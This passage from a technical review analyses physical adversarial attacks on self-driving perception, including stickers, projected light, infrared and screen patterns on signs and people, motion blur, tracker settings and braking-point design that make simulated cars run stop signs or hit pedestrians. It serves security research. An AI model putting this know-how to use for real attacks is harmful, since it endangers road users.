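pixels. Take the focal length of 1,400 pixels from earlier examples, a sign 3 metres to the side and 15 metres ahead, and a speed of 13.4 metres per second (30 mph). The sign moves about 250 pixels per second, which gives 0.5 pixels of blur at an exposure of 1/500 second and about 4 pixels at 1/60 second. This is a calculation and not a measurement. It ignores the sign's height above the camera and its growth during the exposure, both of which add a little.

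At that distance the whole sign is 70 pixels wide and a 10-centimetre sticker is about 9. The short exposure would hardly affect the sticker, while the long one would smear it by 4 pixels, nearly half its width. If the detector first shrinks a 1,920-pixel-wide frame to 448 pixels, the longer smear is only about 1 pixel in the image it processes.

Blur also grows steeply as the car gets closer. With a 1/60-second exposure, it is less than half a pixel at 45 metres and nearly 60 pixels at 4 metres, so most of the blur occurs after the car has passed the braking point.

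Unlike the car's forward motion, camera shake shifts the image equally fast at any distance from the sign. If a bump tilts the camera at 10 degrees per second, everything in the image moves at about 244 pixels per second. This is about as fast as the car's own movement shifts the sign at 15 metres, and nearly nine times as fast as at 45 metres. A rough road could therefore blur the small, distant views that matter most for stopping.

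Many cameras also read an image row by row, so a moving object leans slightly in the picture, an effect called rolling shutter. If a camera takes 1/60 second to read 1,080 rows, it reads the 70 rows showing the sign in about a thousandth of a second. At this speed and distance, the sign shifts by a quarter of a pixel in that time, which is too little to matter much.

*ARMOR* (2026), which presents a way to train detectors that look for vehicles from the air, tested the effect of blur with toy cars. The researchers thought it unsafe to drive real cars fast in a small space, so they filmed three palm-sized models with pull-back motors. When the blurred cars had an adversarial patch, an ordinary detector found them with a confidence of 0.11, a fine-tuned one with 0.23, and one trained with the new method with 0.59. Blur alone does not explain the two low figures, because the first two detectors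 did better than the third on blurred cars without a patch. The patch therefore still worked when blurred, though a toy car filmed from above is very different from a road sign.

### A pattern of light on a stop sign

In *SLAP* (2021), Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues used a projector to shine a pattern onto a real stop sign. They drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h on a private road, shortly before sunset, with the headlights on. They filmed from 18 metres away until the sign left the picture at about 7 metres. The two small road-sign classifiers from the 2017 sticker tests did not recognise the sign in any frame. Two detectors, YOLO v3 and Mask R-CNN (a later relative of Faster R-CNN), missed it in more than 77% of frames.

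The phone recorded 240 frames per second, so an approach at those speeds would have produced roughly 630 to 950 frames. That is eight times as many as an ordinary phone video of the same drive, but the extra frames are nearly identical to the ones next to them. Lovisotto and colleagues also grouped the frames into ten distance bands and reported how often each model detected the sign in each band. Unlike a single percentage, these rates show where along the road the detections occurred.

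The high frame rate also kept the images sharp. A camera that takes 240 pictures per second cannot expose any of them for longer than 1/240 second. At 15 km/h and 15 metres from the sign, the blur formula gives at most about a third of a pixel of blur, assuming the camera and roadside offset from the earlier example.

A car's camera might expose for longer at dusk. In Lovisotto and colleagues' indoor tests at the same light level, 120 lux, their webcam automatically set its exposure to 33 milliseconds. With that exposure, a car moving at 30 mph would record a sign 15 metres away with about 8 pixels of blur. Dim light suits a projected pattern, but it is also when a fast car's images would blur most. A slow drive filmed at 240 frames per second could not test that combination.

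Light had a much larger effect than any reported effect of speed. Indoors, one of the classifiers failed to recognise the sign in nearly all frames at 120 lux but in only 13% at 600 lux. Full sunlight is around 18,000 lux. The distances also limit the result, since only the first 3 metres of the filmed stretch lie before the point where a car travelling at 30 mph would have to start braking.

Other light-based attacks can become more effective as the car approaches, the opposite of most printed patterns. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the model misread the sign 77.6% of the time when a moving vehicle's camera first picked it up, and gave the main wrong label 46.7% of the time. Both figures rose as the vehicle came closer. The researchers argue that the nearer readings may matter more because a car may overwrite earlier ones.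 That is plausible for a speed limit, but misreading a stop sign may do much less harm if the car has already begun to brake.

### The longest unbroken miss

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, replaced the per-frame rate with the longest run of consecutive frames in which the detector missed a person, which is closer to what a driver would care about. They printed a pattern on A4 paper, fixed it to the chest of a person standing still and drove towards the person at about 7 km/h. An iPhone 15 Pro in the car filmed the approach from 20 metres to zero at 30 frames per second.

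Cao and colleagues tested their pattern against YOLO v4-tiny, a small detector from 2020. The detector missed the person holding the pattern for up to 69 consecutive frames, or 2.30 seconds, and this longest run came in the last 4 metres. With three earlier patterns under the same set-up, the longest runs were 12, 9 and 5 frames. When the person held blank paper, the detector found them reliably, with a confidence above 0.9.

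Cao and colleagues also use a strict definition of a miss, counting a person as missed only if no predicted box touches them. Under the usual scoring rule, an attack succeeds if no box overlaps the person well enough. A box around just the head and shoulders can therefore count as a success for the attacker, although a car would probably still brake for a person detected that way. In the group's tests on digital images, an earlier pattern had a success rate of 52% against YOLO v3 under the usual rule and 36% under the strict one, which counts the images where at least one person is missed completely.

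The longest run of missed frames can show a danger that is not apparent from the per-frame success rate. A drive of 20 metres at 7 km/h gives about 310 frames. If the detector had missed the person only in those 69 frames, the attack's per-frame success rate would have been just 22%, even though the person went undetected for the last two seconds before contact.

The length of a run in frames or seconds depends on the speed of the car. At 7 km/h, a car covers about 4.5 metres in 2.30 seconds. At 30 mph it would cover that distance in a third of a second and record about 10 frames, so an equally effective pattern would look seven times weaker. Reporting the run's length in metres, along with the distance at which it starts, would avoid this.

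The starting distance also matters because the range at which a missed detection is dangerous depends on the car's speed. Cao and colleagues concentrate on close range because they think successful attacks from farther away are unlikely to be very dangerous. That is reasonable at 7 km/h, when a car braking hard can stop within about a third of a metre. But at 30 mph, a pattern that works only in the last 4 metres takes effect too late to prevent the car from stopping, so missed detections farther away are more dangerous.

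### A screen on another vehicle

In most drive-by tests the altered object stands still, but in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) displayed an adversarial pattern on a seven-inch screen on the side of a small robot car. A second robot car carried the camera and a YOLOv5 detector trained to recognise traffic signs. The pattern was meant to make the detector label a nearby sign as a stop sign, so that the camera car would halt at a junction and let the other car go first.

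They scored about 1,000 frames for each of three signs and counted a success when the detector, with confidence above 0.5, reported a stop sign instead of the real sign.

| Real sign | Screen, pattern changes with distance | Screen, fixed pattern | Printed pattern | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0% |

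Chahe and colleagues used a changing pattern in response to the narrow range of distances described in a 2017 paper by Lu and colleagues, which they cite. They prepared separate patterns for near, middle and far views, and the screen switched between them as the cars moved. Switching added 3 to 10 percentage points. Most of the advantage over paper came from the screen itself, which can show colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

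These rates are low compared with those for altered stop signs, but a few consecutive false detections might be enough to cause an unnecessary stop, depending on how the car's software confirms a sign. Hiding a stop sign requires the detector to fail for most of the approach. Chahe and colleagues show sequences in which the robot car halts, but don't count how many approaches ended that way. They give no speed for either car, so their test doesn't measure the effect of speed.

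### Tests at more than one speed

In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested two objects against detectors at a walking pace of about 6 km/h and at about 30 km/h (19 mph), which is closer to the speed of ordinary local traffic. One object was a real stop sign with stickers designed to hide it, and the other was a poster, 60 centimetres square, designed to make a detector report a stop sign that wasn't there. On a sunny day, they drove towards each from 25 metres away, both on a straight road and at a crossroads where the car turned left.

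Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues presented a similar comparison in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* in February 2026. They cast a pattern of near-infrared light onto traffic signs, which people cannot see but a camera without an infrared filter records. With the camera at the height of the rear-view mirror, they started 30 metres away and drove past the signs at 10 km/h and at 30 km/h. They write that they could not safely go faster. They tested four ways of making a classifier misread a sign and one way of hiding a sign from a detector.

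| Test | Slower drive | 30 km/h | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (slower drive at 6 km/h) | | | |
| Stickers hide stop sign, straight road | 75% | 72% | −3 |
| Stickers hide stop sign, crossroads | 64% | 60% | −4 |
| Poster creates stop sign, straight road | 63% | 76% | +13 |
| Poster creates stop sign, crossroads | 81% | 78% | −3 |
| Zimmer and colleagues (slower drive at 10 km/h) | | | |
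| Speed limit read as the lowest limit | 99.4% | 98.0% | −1.4 |
| Speed limit read as the highest limit | 93.7% | 90.0% | −3.7 |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% | −11.8 |
| Any sign read as any other | 84.8% | 84.4% | −0.4 |
| Sign hidden from the detector | 79.8% | 85.7% | +5.9 |

The per-frame success rate fell in seven of the nine comparisons, usually by less than 4 points, and rose in the other two. This is weak evidence of a small loss for the attacker, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

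A few failed frames could also account for the small changes in success rate. Zimmer and colleagues mention a 163-frame video in which the attack failed in one frame, which gives the 99.4% in the table. At three times the speed, the same camera would have recorded about 54 frames over the same stretch, and one failure would give a success rate of 98.1%, almost exactly the figure for 30 km/h. The apparent drop may therefore come from one failed frame in each video. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the failure in the longer video to motion blur, though they don't report measuring the blur.

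The 12-point drop for the stop sign is harder to dismiss, but it may still come from a single pair of drives. The moving-car data set contains 1,158 images of altered signs. One drive for each of the ten conditions would have produced about 1,090 at these frame counts, so few drives were probably repeated. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to slight differences in the car's path and to the several hours over which they drove. Either could have produced the drop without any effect of speed.

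Zhao and colleagues don't report how many drives they made. At 30 frames per second, the rate they give for their other videos, an approach from 25 metres at 30 km/h has about 90 frames. A change of 3 or 4 percentage points is about three frames. Even the 13-point rise for the poster is about 12 frames, which could all come from one short stretch of road.

The blur formula may explain why they found so little effect on stickers. With the earlier example's camera and roadside offset, a sign 15 metres away moves across the image at about 156 pixels per second when the car is travelling at 30 km/h. An exposure of 1/500 second, which is plausible on a sunny day, would therefore produce about a third of a pixel of blur. The passenger filming the sign may also have turned the phone to follow it, which would have reduced the blur further.

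A third comparison was less favourable to the attacker. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) tested fluorescent patterns that show up under an ultraviolet lamp. Below 10 km/h, all four classifiers tested misread the sign in more than 93% of cases. The attack succeeded less often as speed rose, with a 77% success rate against Faster R-CNN at 15 km/h. The researchers attribute the decline to rapid changes in the sign's angle and to reflections from the fluorescent material.

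The first part of that explanation is doubtful. A model that processes each frame separately cannot respond to how quickly the angle changes between frames, and a faster car passes through the same angles as a slow one. Speed could affect the results by blurring the image or by changing the scene faster than the camera's automatic exposure can adjust. It could also appear to affect them if the faster videos happened to contain a different mix of distances.

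### Counting a window of frames

Zhao and colleagues noted that an average over a whole video can hide a stretch where the attack is more dangerous. They filmed separate outdoor tests from 25 metres to about 1 metre away, with the camera always facing the sign. For these tests, they reported both the overall success rate and the highest rate in any 100 consecutive frames filmed more than 10 metres from the sign. With three of the four sticker styles, YOLO v3 missed the sign in more than half of all frames and in more than 93% of the frames in the most successful 100-frame stretch. The fourth style, whose stickers matched the red of the sign, succeeded in only about 30% of all frames.

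Speed complicates this measure just as it complicates the longest unbroken miss. A window of 100 frames lasts 3.3 seconds. In that time, a car covers 5.6 metres at 6 km/h but nearly 28 metres at 30 km/h, which is more than the whole approach in the road test. An attacker who achieves 93% over a window at walking pace has therefore shown much less than one who achieves it at road speed.

### The driving tests side by side

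The table also includes *Rogue Signs* (2018), whose set-up matches the one Sitawarin and colleagues used that year. Its score needs careful interpretation because the researchers counted only frames in which the first stage of their software had found the sign. The percentages also look more precise than they are, since 45 successes in 47 frames would give 95.74% and 30 in 53 would give 56.60%.

| Test | Year | Object | Camera | Speed | Start | Approaches | Per-frame success, unless noted |
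|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rogue Signs* | 2018 | Printed signs and logos | GoPro, 30 frames per second | About 16 km/h | 24 m | Not stated | 56.60–95.74% of frames in which the sign was found |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2018 | Stickers on stop sign; poster | Phone | 6 and 30 km/h | 25 m | Not stated | 60–81% |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | 2021 | Stop sign with projected light | iPhone X, 240 frames per second | 10–15 km/h | 18 m | Not stated | 100% for classifiers, over 77% for detectors |
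| Chahe and colleagues | 2023 | Screen on a robot car | Zed 2 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 18.0–39.9% with changing pattern |
| Cao and colleagues | 2025 | Printed pattern on a person | iPhone 15 Pro, 30 frames per second | About 7 km/h | 20 m | Not stated | Longest miss 69 frames (2.30 s) |
| Zimmer and colleagues | 2026 | Signs under infrared light | Camera at the rear-view mirror | 10 and 30 km/h | 30 m | Probably 10 | 79.8–99.4% |

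The highest speed in the table is 30 km/h (19 mph), well below the 25 to 35 mph usual on American roads with stop signs. Only one row includes the number of approaches, and that number is an estimate.

Many physical tests from 2025 and 2026 cannot fill these gaps because they use still photographs or fixed distances. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which tests patterns around the edge of a sign, reports close to 80% success in photographs of A4 prints. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tests an infrared display in front of signs at distances from 5 to 20 metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows pictures of cars and people that the detector missed in real scenes, but gives no speeds or frame counts.

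Researchers have also used vision-language models, which process images and text together, to train smaller models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used photographs of a speed-limit sign with two printed bars to test four classifiers trained this way. They classified it correctly in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 of 16 for ordinary versions. The photographs were taken from 0.76 to 4.58 metres away, so the test covers only the end of an approach, after the point where a car at 30 mph would have to start braking.

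### Whether anyone has isolated speed

None of the three speed comparisons held everything else constant. The path and light vary slightly between drives, and the published figures don't include enough repeated drives to separate those differences from the effect of speed. Still, the three comparisons together make it unlikely that going from walking pace to 30 km/h reliably stops a printed pattern from working in good light. They don't show what happens at 30 mph, on a rough road or at dusk.

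Researchers can simulate part of the effect of speed by editing slow footage. Taking every fifth frame of a video filmed at 6 km/h gives the same distance between frames as a drive at 30 km/h, with the same path and light as the original. A program can then add the blur that the formula predicts. If the edited video gives the same result as a real drive at 30 km/h, shaking and the camera's automatic adjustments have little effect. Researchers would still need repeated drives at each speed to make that comparison.

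Even a perfect experiment of this kind would miss the largest effect of speed, which is that stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Zhao and colleagues' stickers hid the stop sign in 72% of frames on the straight road at 30 km/h, and they worked better from far away than from close up. If all the detections came in the last 28% of the 25 metres, the detector would first find the sign from 7 metres away. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 6 metres to stop under hard braking, so it could just stop if it reacted at once. At 30 mph (48 km/h), the stickers could still hide the sign in 72% of frames, but the car would need 15 metres to stop and would run the stop sign.

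## A 2023 study of whether missed frames lead to missed stops

In nearly all the driving tests since 2017, a person drove the car and researchers counted the missed frames afterwards, so no software had to decide whether to brake. Wang and colleagues, at the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University, wanted to know what a self-driving car would have done with the same detections. They measured how often four detectors missed altered stop signs at each distance, then fed those miss rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The most effective existing design hid the sign in an average of 71.2% of frames, but the simulated car still stopped at the line.

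### Filming the signs from the lane

For each detector, Wang and colleagues picked the most effective published design they knew of. They used Eykholt and colleagues' stickers against YOLO v2, Zhao and colleagues' design against YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, and a 2022 design called FTE against YOLO v5 and YOLO v3. None of the groups supplied code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Eykholt and FTE designs and printed Zhao's from images his group had shared. They printed every sign at full size on large sheets joined together.

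To check their copy of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, Wang and colleagues repeated the original outdoor test over the last 30 feet. YOLO v2 missed the sign in 61.0% of frames, close to the original 63.5%. The sign made for Faster R-CNN worked much less well. That detector missed it in about 47% of frames between 40 and 45 metres and in none at closer range. Wang and colleagues suspect that their trained copy of Faster R-CNN differed from the one the sign was made for, so this result is weak evidence of how well a matched pattern would work.

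For the main measurements, they moved an iPhone along the lane towards the roadside sign, from 45 metres to 4 metres away. They filmed this stretch in nine separate distance bands, eight of them 5 metres long and the nearest 1 metre long, and calculated each detection rate from at least 400 frames.

Filming from the lane seems to have made a difference. YOLO v2 missed the rebuilt stickers in 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres and in 41.8% between 4 and 5 metres. Even if it had missed them in every frame closer than 4 metres, a steady approach from 30 feet would give a miss rate of about 53%, well below the 61.0% in the check. The light and the place may have differed too, so the camera's path is only the most likely explanation.

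The 400 frames contain less information than 400 independent frames would. If the phone recorded 30 frames per second and crossed each 5-metre band once, it moved at less than 0.4 metres per second, and neighbouring frames were taken about a centimetre apart. A car at 30 mph crosses the same band in 0.37 seconds. The rates are therefore precise only for that sign, filmed on that day at very low speed, without the blur or shaking of a moving car.

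### The simulated car

The researchers used SVL, a driving simulator, with a map of San Francisco on a sunny day at noon. For each frame, the simulator supplied a correct detection of the stop sign, and a program dropped it at random with the probability measured on the real road. If a detector had missed the real sign in 60% of frames in some band, each detection in that band had a 60% chance of being dropped. The researchers used this method instead of running the detectors on the simulator's images, which might look too unlike real ones.

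The remaining detections went to a tracker, which predicts where each object will appear next and matches new detections to those predictions. A planner from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, decided when to stop, and a controller from the driver-assistance program OpenPilot operated the brakes. The car approached at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed, from random starting positions. A run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

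| Altered sign | Detector | Average miss rate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues' stickers | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues' stickers | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

Wang, Luo and colleagues, in *Poster*, identify the simulation platform as PASS, which came from the *SoK* review of attacks on automated driving.

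### How a tracker treats missed frames

A detector processes each frame separately, and a tracker links its detections across frames. The tracker confirms an object only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, which filters out brief false alarms. It then keeps the object until the detector has missed it in a set number of consecutive frames. Any detection before then resets the count to zero.

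Wang and colleagues list three pairs of settings. The distances below are based on a speed of 30 mph and 20 frames per second, the rate they use in their own calculations.

| Tracker settings | Detections in a row to confirm | Misses in a row to drop | Distance covered during those misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 4 | 6 | 4 m |
| Autoware (open-source driving software) | 3 | 5 | 3.4 m |
| A research tracker | 4 | 40 | 27 m |

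*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses different settings. In its safety case, the tracker drops a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash.

The 98% figure that Jia and colleagues gave in 2019 comes from the longest of these memories, a recommended setting of two seconds, or 60 frames at 30 frames per second. They reasoned that an attack must fool the detector in all 60 frames. Fooling it in 59 of 60, or 98.3%, is not enough, because a single detection resets the count. But this requirement applies to an unbroken run of frames, and the average over a whole approach can be much lower. If a detector misses a sign in 60 consecutive frames out of 240 and finds it in the rest, the attack's per-frame success rate is 25% and the tracker still drops the sign. *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020) uses the length of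 the run directly and treats an attack as valid only if it outlasts the tracker's memory.

Jia and colleagues' attack on the tracker needs only a few frames. It erases the true box and makes the detector draw another one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the shifted box to the same object and calculates a false speed for it, so its prediction drifts away from the real object. When the detector recovers, the tracker may no longer match its prediction to the real object, and then has to confirm the object again. By comparison, erasing the box for three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time in their 20 video clips of traffic. The researchers altered vehicles in recorded video, so the result does not show that a printed pattern on a stop sign could do this from a moving car.

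### The braking point

The braking point moves with the car's speed. With constant braking a, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

At a hard braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. To cause a violation, an attacker has to keep the tracker from tracking the sign when the car reaches the point where it must start braking.

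Wang and colleagues' example is Zhao and colleagues' stickers on YOLO v3 at 30 mph. In the last 5 metres before the braking point, from 20 to 15 metres away, the detector found the clean sign in every frame and the altered one in 90.4%. Almost all the misses behind the 53.1% average happened farther away. If the tracker has already confirmed the sign and the detector has a 9.6% chance of missing it in each frame, the chance that it misses the sign in all of the next six frames is less than one in a million.

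Confirming the sign in time is less certain. A car at 30 mph that processes 20 frames per second gets about 15 frames between 25 and 15 metres. YOLO v3 detected this sign in 38.2% of frames in the first half of that stretch and 90.4% in the second. If detections occur at random at those rates and the tracker needs four in a row, it has a little over a 90% chance of confirming the sign before the braking point. A car with that tracker would occasionally miss a stop, but there could easily be no misses in ten runs. Even if the true violation rate were 20%, ten runs would include no violations about 11% of the time.

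The row of zeros in Wang and colleagues' summary table indicates no violations at any of the three speeds, with either clean or altered signs. This can't be right for YOLO v2 at 35 mph, because that detector never found the clean sign from beyond 20 metres and the car needs slightly more than 20 metres to stop. A later table leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph, because it includes only cases where the car always stopped for a clean sign. Under the same restriction, the 71.2% sign has a meaningful result only at 25 mph.

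### How much of the 71.2% came from the stickers

The stickers added little to the miss rates for the clean sign. The table below lists miss rates calculated from the published detection rates. The averages for the clean sign are calculated from the table and do not appear in the paper.

| Distance | YOLO v2, clean | YOLO v2, altered | YOLO v5, clean | YOLO v5, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
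| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% | 1.3% | 11.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 10.6% | 51.6% |
| 30–35 m | 100% | 100% | 47.7% | 96.1% |
| 35–40 m | 100% | 100% | 74.7% | 100% |
| 40–45 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the nine bands | 66.4% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 41.0% |

YOLO v2 missed the stop sign with stickers in 71.2% of frames and the clean sign in 66.4%, averaged over the nine distance bands, so the stickers account for less than 5 percentage points. Five of the bands lie beyond 20 metres, where this detector could not detect an ordinary stop sign, and they contribute 55.6 points to both averages.

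Even that gap depends on the averaging, which gives the 1-metre band as much weight as each 5-metre band, although a car at a steady speed spends five times as long in a 5-metre band. Weighted by length, the rates are 72.9% for the clean sign and 74.1% for the altered one. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The stickers hid the sign only within 10 metres, when a car at 25 mph must already be braking.

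FTE had a larger effect on YOLO v5, raising the average by 15 points. The effect was largest between 25 and 35 metres, where the detector often found a clean sign but mostly missed the altered one. A car at 35 mph has not yet reached its braking point at those distances. Between 25 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign in 88.2% of frames, soon enough for the car to stop.

### Why most frames show a small sign

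Wang and colleagues blame the weak results partly on how attackers choose the views they design for. Attackers typically simulate signs of many sizes and use each size equally often, but a camera on a moving car records some sizes more often than others.

When a car approaches a sign at a steady speed, the pinhole formula implies that the number of frames at each image size is inversely proportional to the square of that size. This is because the frames are evenly spaced along the road and the sign grows slowly in the image at first. The frame rate and the speed change only the total number of frames. With the focal length of 1,400 pixels used in earlier examples, a sign 0.75 metres wide grows from 30 to 31 pixels over 1.1 metres of driving, and from 100 to 101 pixels over only 10 centimetres.

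In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used sign widths from 30 to 416 pixels. About 75% of the frames in that range show the sign less than 100 pixels wide, but an attacker who uses all sizes equally puts only 18% of the effort into signs that small. When the researchers simulated 30 drives at 25 mph and measured the sign in each frame, the sizes followed a similar distribution.

In the same experiment, the miss rates of two patterns differed far more just before the braking point than on average. The researchers made one pattern for sizes from 30 to 100 pixels and another for the full range, and tested both in simulation. Their average miss rates were 70.5% and 51.9%. Between 15 and 20 metres, just before the braking point at 30 mph, the rates were 81.1% and 1.0%.

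### Signs designed for the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues then used a method they call SysAdv to design new signs for distances between the braking point and the farthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign. They weighted the sign sizes to match what a moving camera would record. Across the combinations they tested, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average.

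The average miss rates rose much less, by 17 to 21 points. The new sign for YOLO v5 reached 62.3%, lower than the 71.2% of the old stickers for YOLO v2. The old stickers caused no violations at 25 mph, while the new sign made the car pass the line in eight of ten runs at 30 mph and in all ten at 35 mph.

At 25 mph, the same new sign caused no missed stops. The simulation took its miss rates from the same videos at all three speeds, so the difference came from the braking point. YOLO v5 missed the sign in 93.4% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, 47.2% between 15 and 20 metres, and 4.3% between 10 and 15 metres. A car at 25 mph drives through that last range before it has to brake, but a car at 35 mph has to brake earlier, before detection becomes reliable.

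Existing designs caused more failures with pedestrians than with stop signs. When the pedestrian wore a published T-shirt pattern without these changes, the simulated car hit them in 47% of runs on average. The redesigned pattern raised this to 82%. Wang and colleagues don't report runs with a person in an ordinary shirt, so some of the collisions may be due to the detectors' normal misses.

### Different trackers and gentler brakes

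The finding that existing signs caused no violations also depends on how hard the car brakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the YOLO v5 test at 35 mph with the three tracker settings and two braking rates. At 6 metres per second squared, the original FTE sign never caused a violation. At a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Across all six combinations, the average violation rate was 18% for the original sign and 98% for the redesigned one.

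Gentle braking moves the braking point farther from the sign, into the region where the original sign works. From 35 mph, the car would have to start braking 36 metres away. YOLO v5 never found the altered sign from beyond 35 metres, so a car limited to that braking rate should have crossed the line every time, and the violation rates of 20% and 50% are surprisingly low. Perhaps the controller could brake harder than the setting suggests, or the stop line was farther on than the sign. The study has no clean-sign runs at these settings, and YOLO v5 missed the clean sign in about three quarters of frames between 35 and 40 metres, so some of the violations might have happened without any stickers.

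### Real misses come in groups

Dropping detections at random treats each frame as independent. However, Motro and Ghosh (2019) point out in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that detections in neighbouring frames are highly correlated, because a detector tends to repeat its mistake when it sees nearly the same thing again. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for driving software, notes that errors due to rain or snow may be independent from frame to frame, but errors due to the surface of an object keep recurring. An adversarial pattern is a lasting feature of a surface, so the misses it causes should cluster.

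Clustered misses can help either the attacker or the car. Suppose a detector misses a sign in half of the 15 frames that a car at 30 mph gets between 25 and 15 metres. If each miss is independent, the chance of four detections in a row, enough for Apollo's tracker to confirm the sign, is 37%. The chance of six misses in a row, enough to drop a confirmed sign, is 9%. If instead the hits form one block and the misses another, both runs are certain to occur. The car then has a confirmed sign just before the braking point if the misses come first, but if the hits come first, the tracker confirms the sign and then drops it.

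Random dropping also hides where within a distance band the miss rate changes. YOLO v5 missed the FTE sign in 51.6% of frames between 25 and 30 metres. Most of those misses may have been in the farther half of the band, but the simulation scattered them across all of it. Wang and colleagues could have avoided both problems by replaying the actual sequence of detections and misses from a continuous video, with frames removed to match the car's speed.

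An earlier experiment shows how much the grouping of missed frames can matter. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) had a simulated car running Apollo follow another vehicle to a red light. They varied the detection rate and the length of the gaps in detection separately, with gaps averaging up to ten seconds, and ran each case at least 30 times. Detecting the vehicle more often helped prevent collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the longest gap had a much stronger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

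Short gaps could still be dangerous in some scenes. When a pedestrian walked across the road and the tracker kept losing and re-creating the track, the car could not estimate the person's speed and failed to brake. The car-following result is the closer comparison for a stop sign, because a stop sign doesn't move. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that no measure of detection quality can suit every car, because driving software differs in the errors it tolerates.

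The effect of missed frames also depends on what the tracker assumes about misses. Motro and Ghosh give the example of a car that has been tracked for some time and has a 99.9% estimated probability of existing when the detector misses it three times in a row. If the tracker treats misses as independent, with a 5% chance each, the probability falls to 11%. If it assumes that misses tend to persist, the probability falls only to 87.5%. The second tracker would be harder to fool with a pattern that hides a sign for a few frames, but it would also take longer to drop objects that are really gone.

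Losing track of an object delays braking even after the object reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated attacks on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. When the vehicle ahead vanished for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as a new object on its return and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Collisions followed in 27.3% of runs. At 30 mph, a car travels 8 metres in 0.6 seconds, more than half the distance it needs to stop.

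### Later tests of the same question

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no real car drove itself in their study, and they leave commercial systems for future work. Most of the follow-up studies are also simulations, but several run a detector on every simulated image, so misses occur in the images where the pattern causes them.

*WIP*, a 2024 workshop paper by Li, Dai and Xiong, reported where along an approach detection fails. They drove a simulated car at 30 mph towards clean stop signs and copies of two altered ones, starting 50 metres away, at three places on a map. They then ran YOLO v5 and YOLO v8 on the video. Between 25 and 5 metres, both detectors usually found all the signs with a confidence of about 0.8, and they detected the altered signs about as well as the clean one. Detection often failed at around 36 metres and again within the last 5 metres.

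They chose 36 metres because a human driver needs about that distance to stop from 30 mph, including reaction time. A car that detects the sign only at 25 metres can still stop, but it brakes later than its passengers expect. The test provides less evidence about attacks because the altered signs used designs made for Faster R-CNN and YOLO v2, so it measured how well those designs transfer to newer detectors. The simulation also did not include a tracker or a braking decision.

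*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reached the opposite result in the same simulator, CARLA. The car stopped correctly for a clean sign. With altered signs, including copies of designs by Chen and colleagues and by Eykholt and colleagues, it detected the sign later, braked late and passed it. The detector's score for the clean sign was only 75%, so a small drop may have been enough to delay detection.

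Wu and colleagues tested a SysAdv sign on a real road in 2026, filming from a vehicle that started 20 metres away. The sign had no effect on an undefended YOLO detector from 20 to 12 metres. The detector then missed the sign in 78% of frames from 12 to 8 metres, in all frames from 8 to 4 metres, and in 46% closer than that. A car at 30 mph would have about 12 frames of good detection before the sign began to fool the detector, and would already need to be braking by then. Evidently, a pattern designed for the right distances may not work at those distances on another detector and camera.

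In a separate trial, an outside team drove at 20 km/h and recorded 10 frames per second. The detector missed one version of the sign in 75.9% of frames and another in 71.9%. These percentages, and those for the same footage with defences switched on, are consistent with totals of 29 and 32 frames. At that speed and frame rate, those totals would cover a single approach of 16 to 18 metres for each sign.

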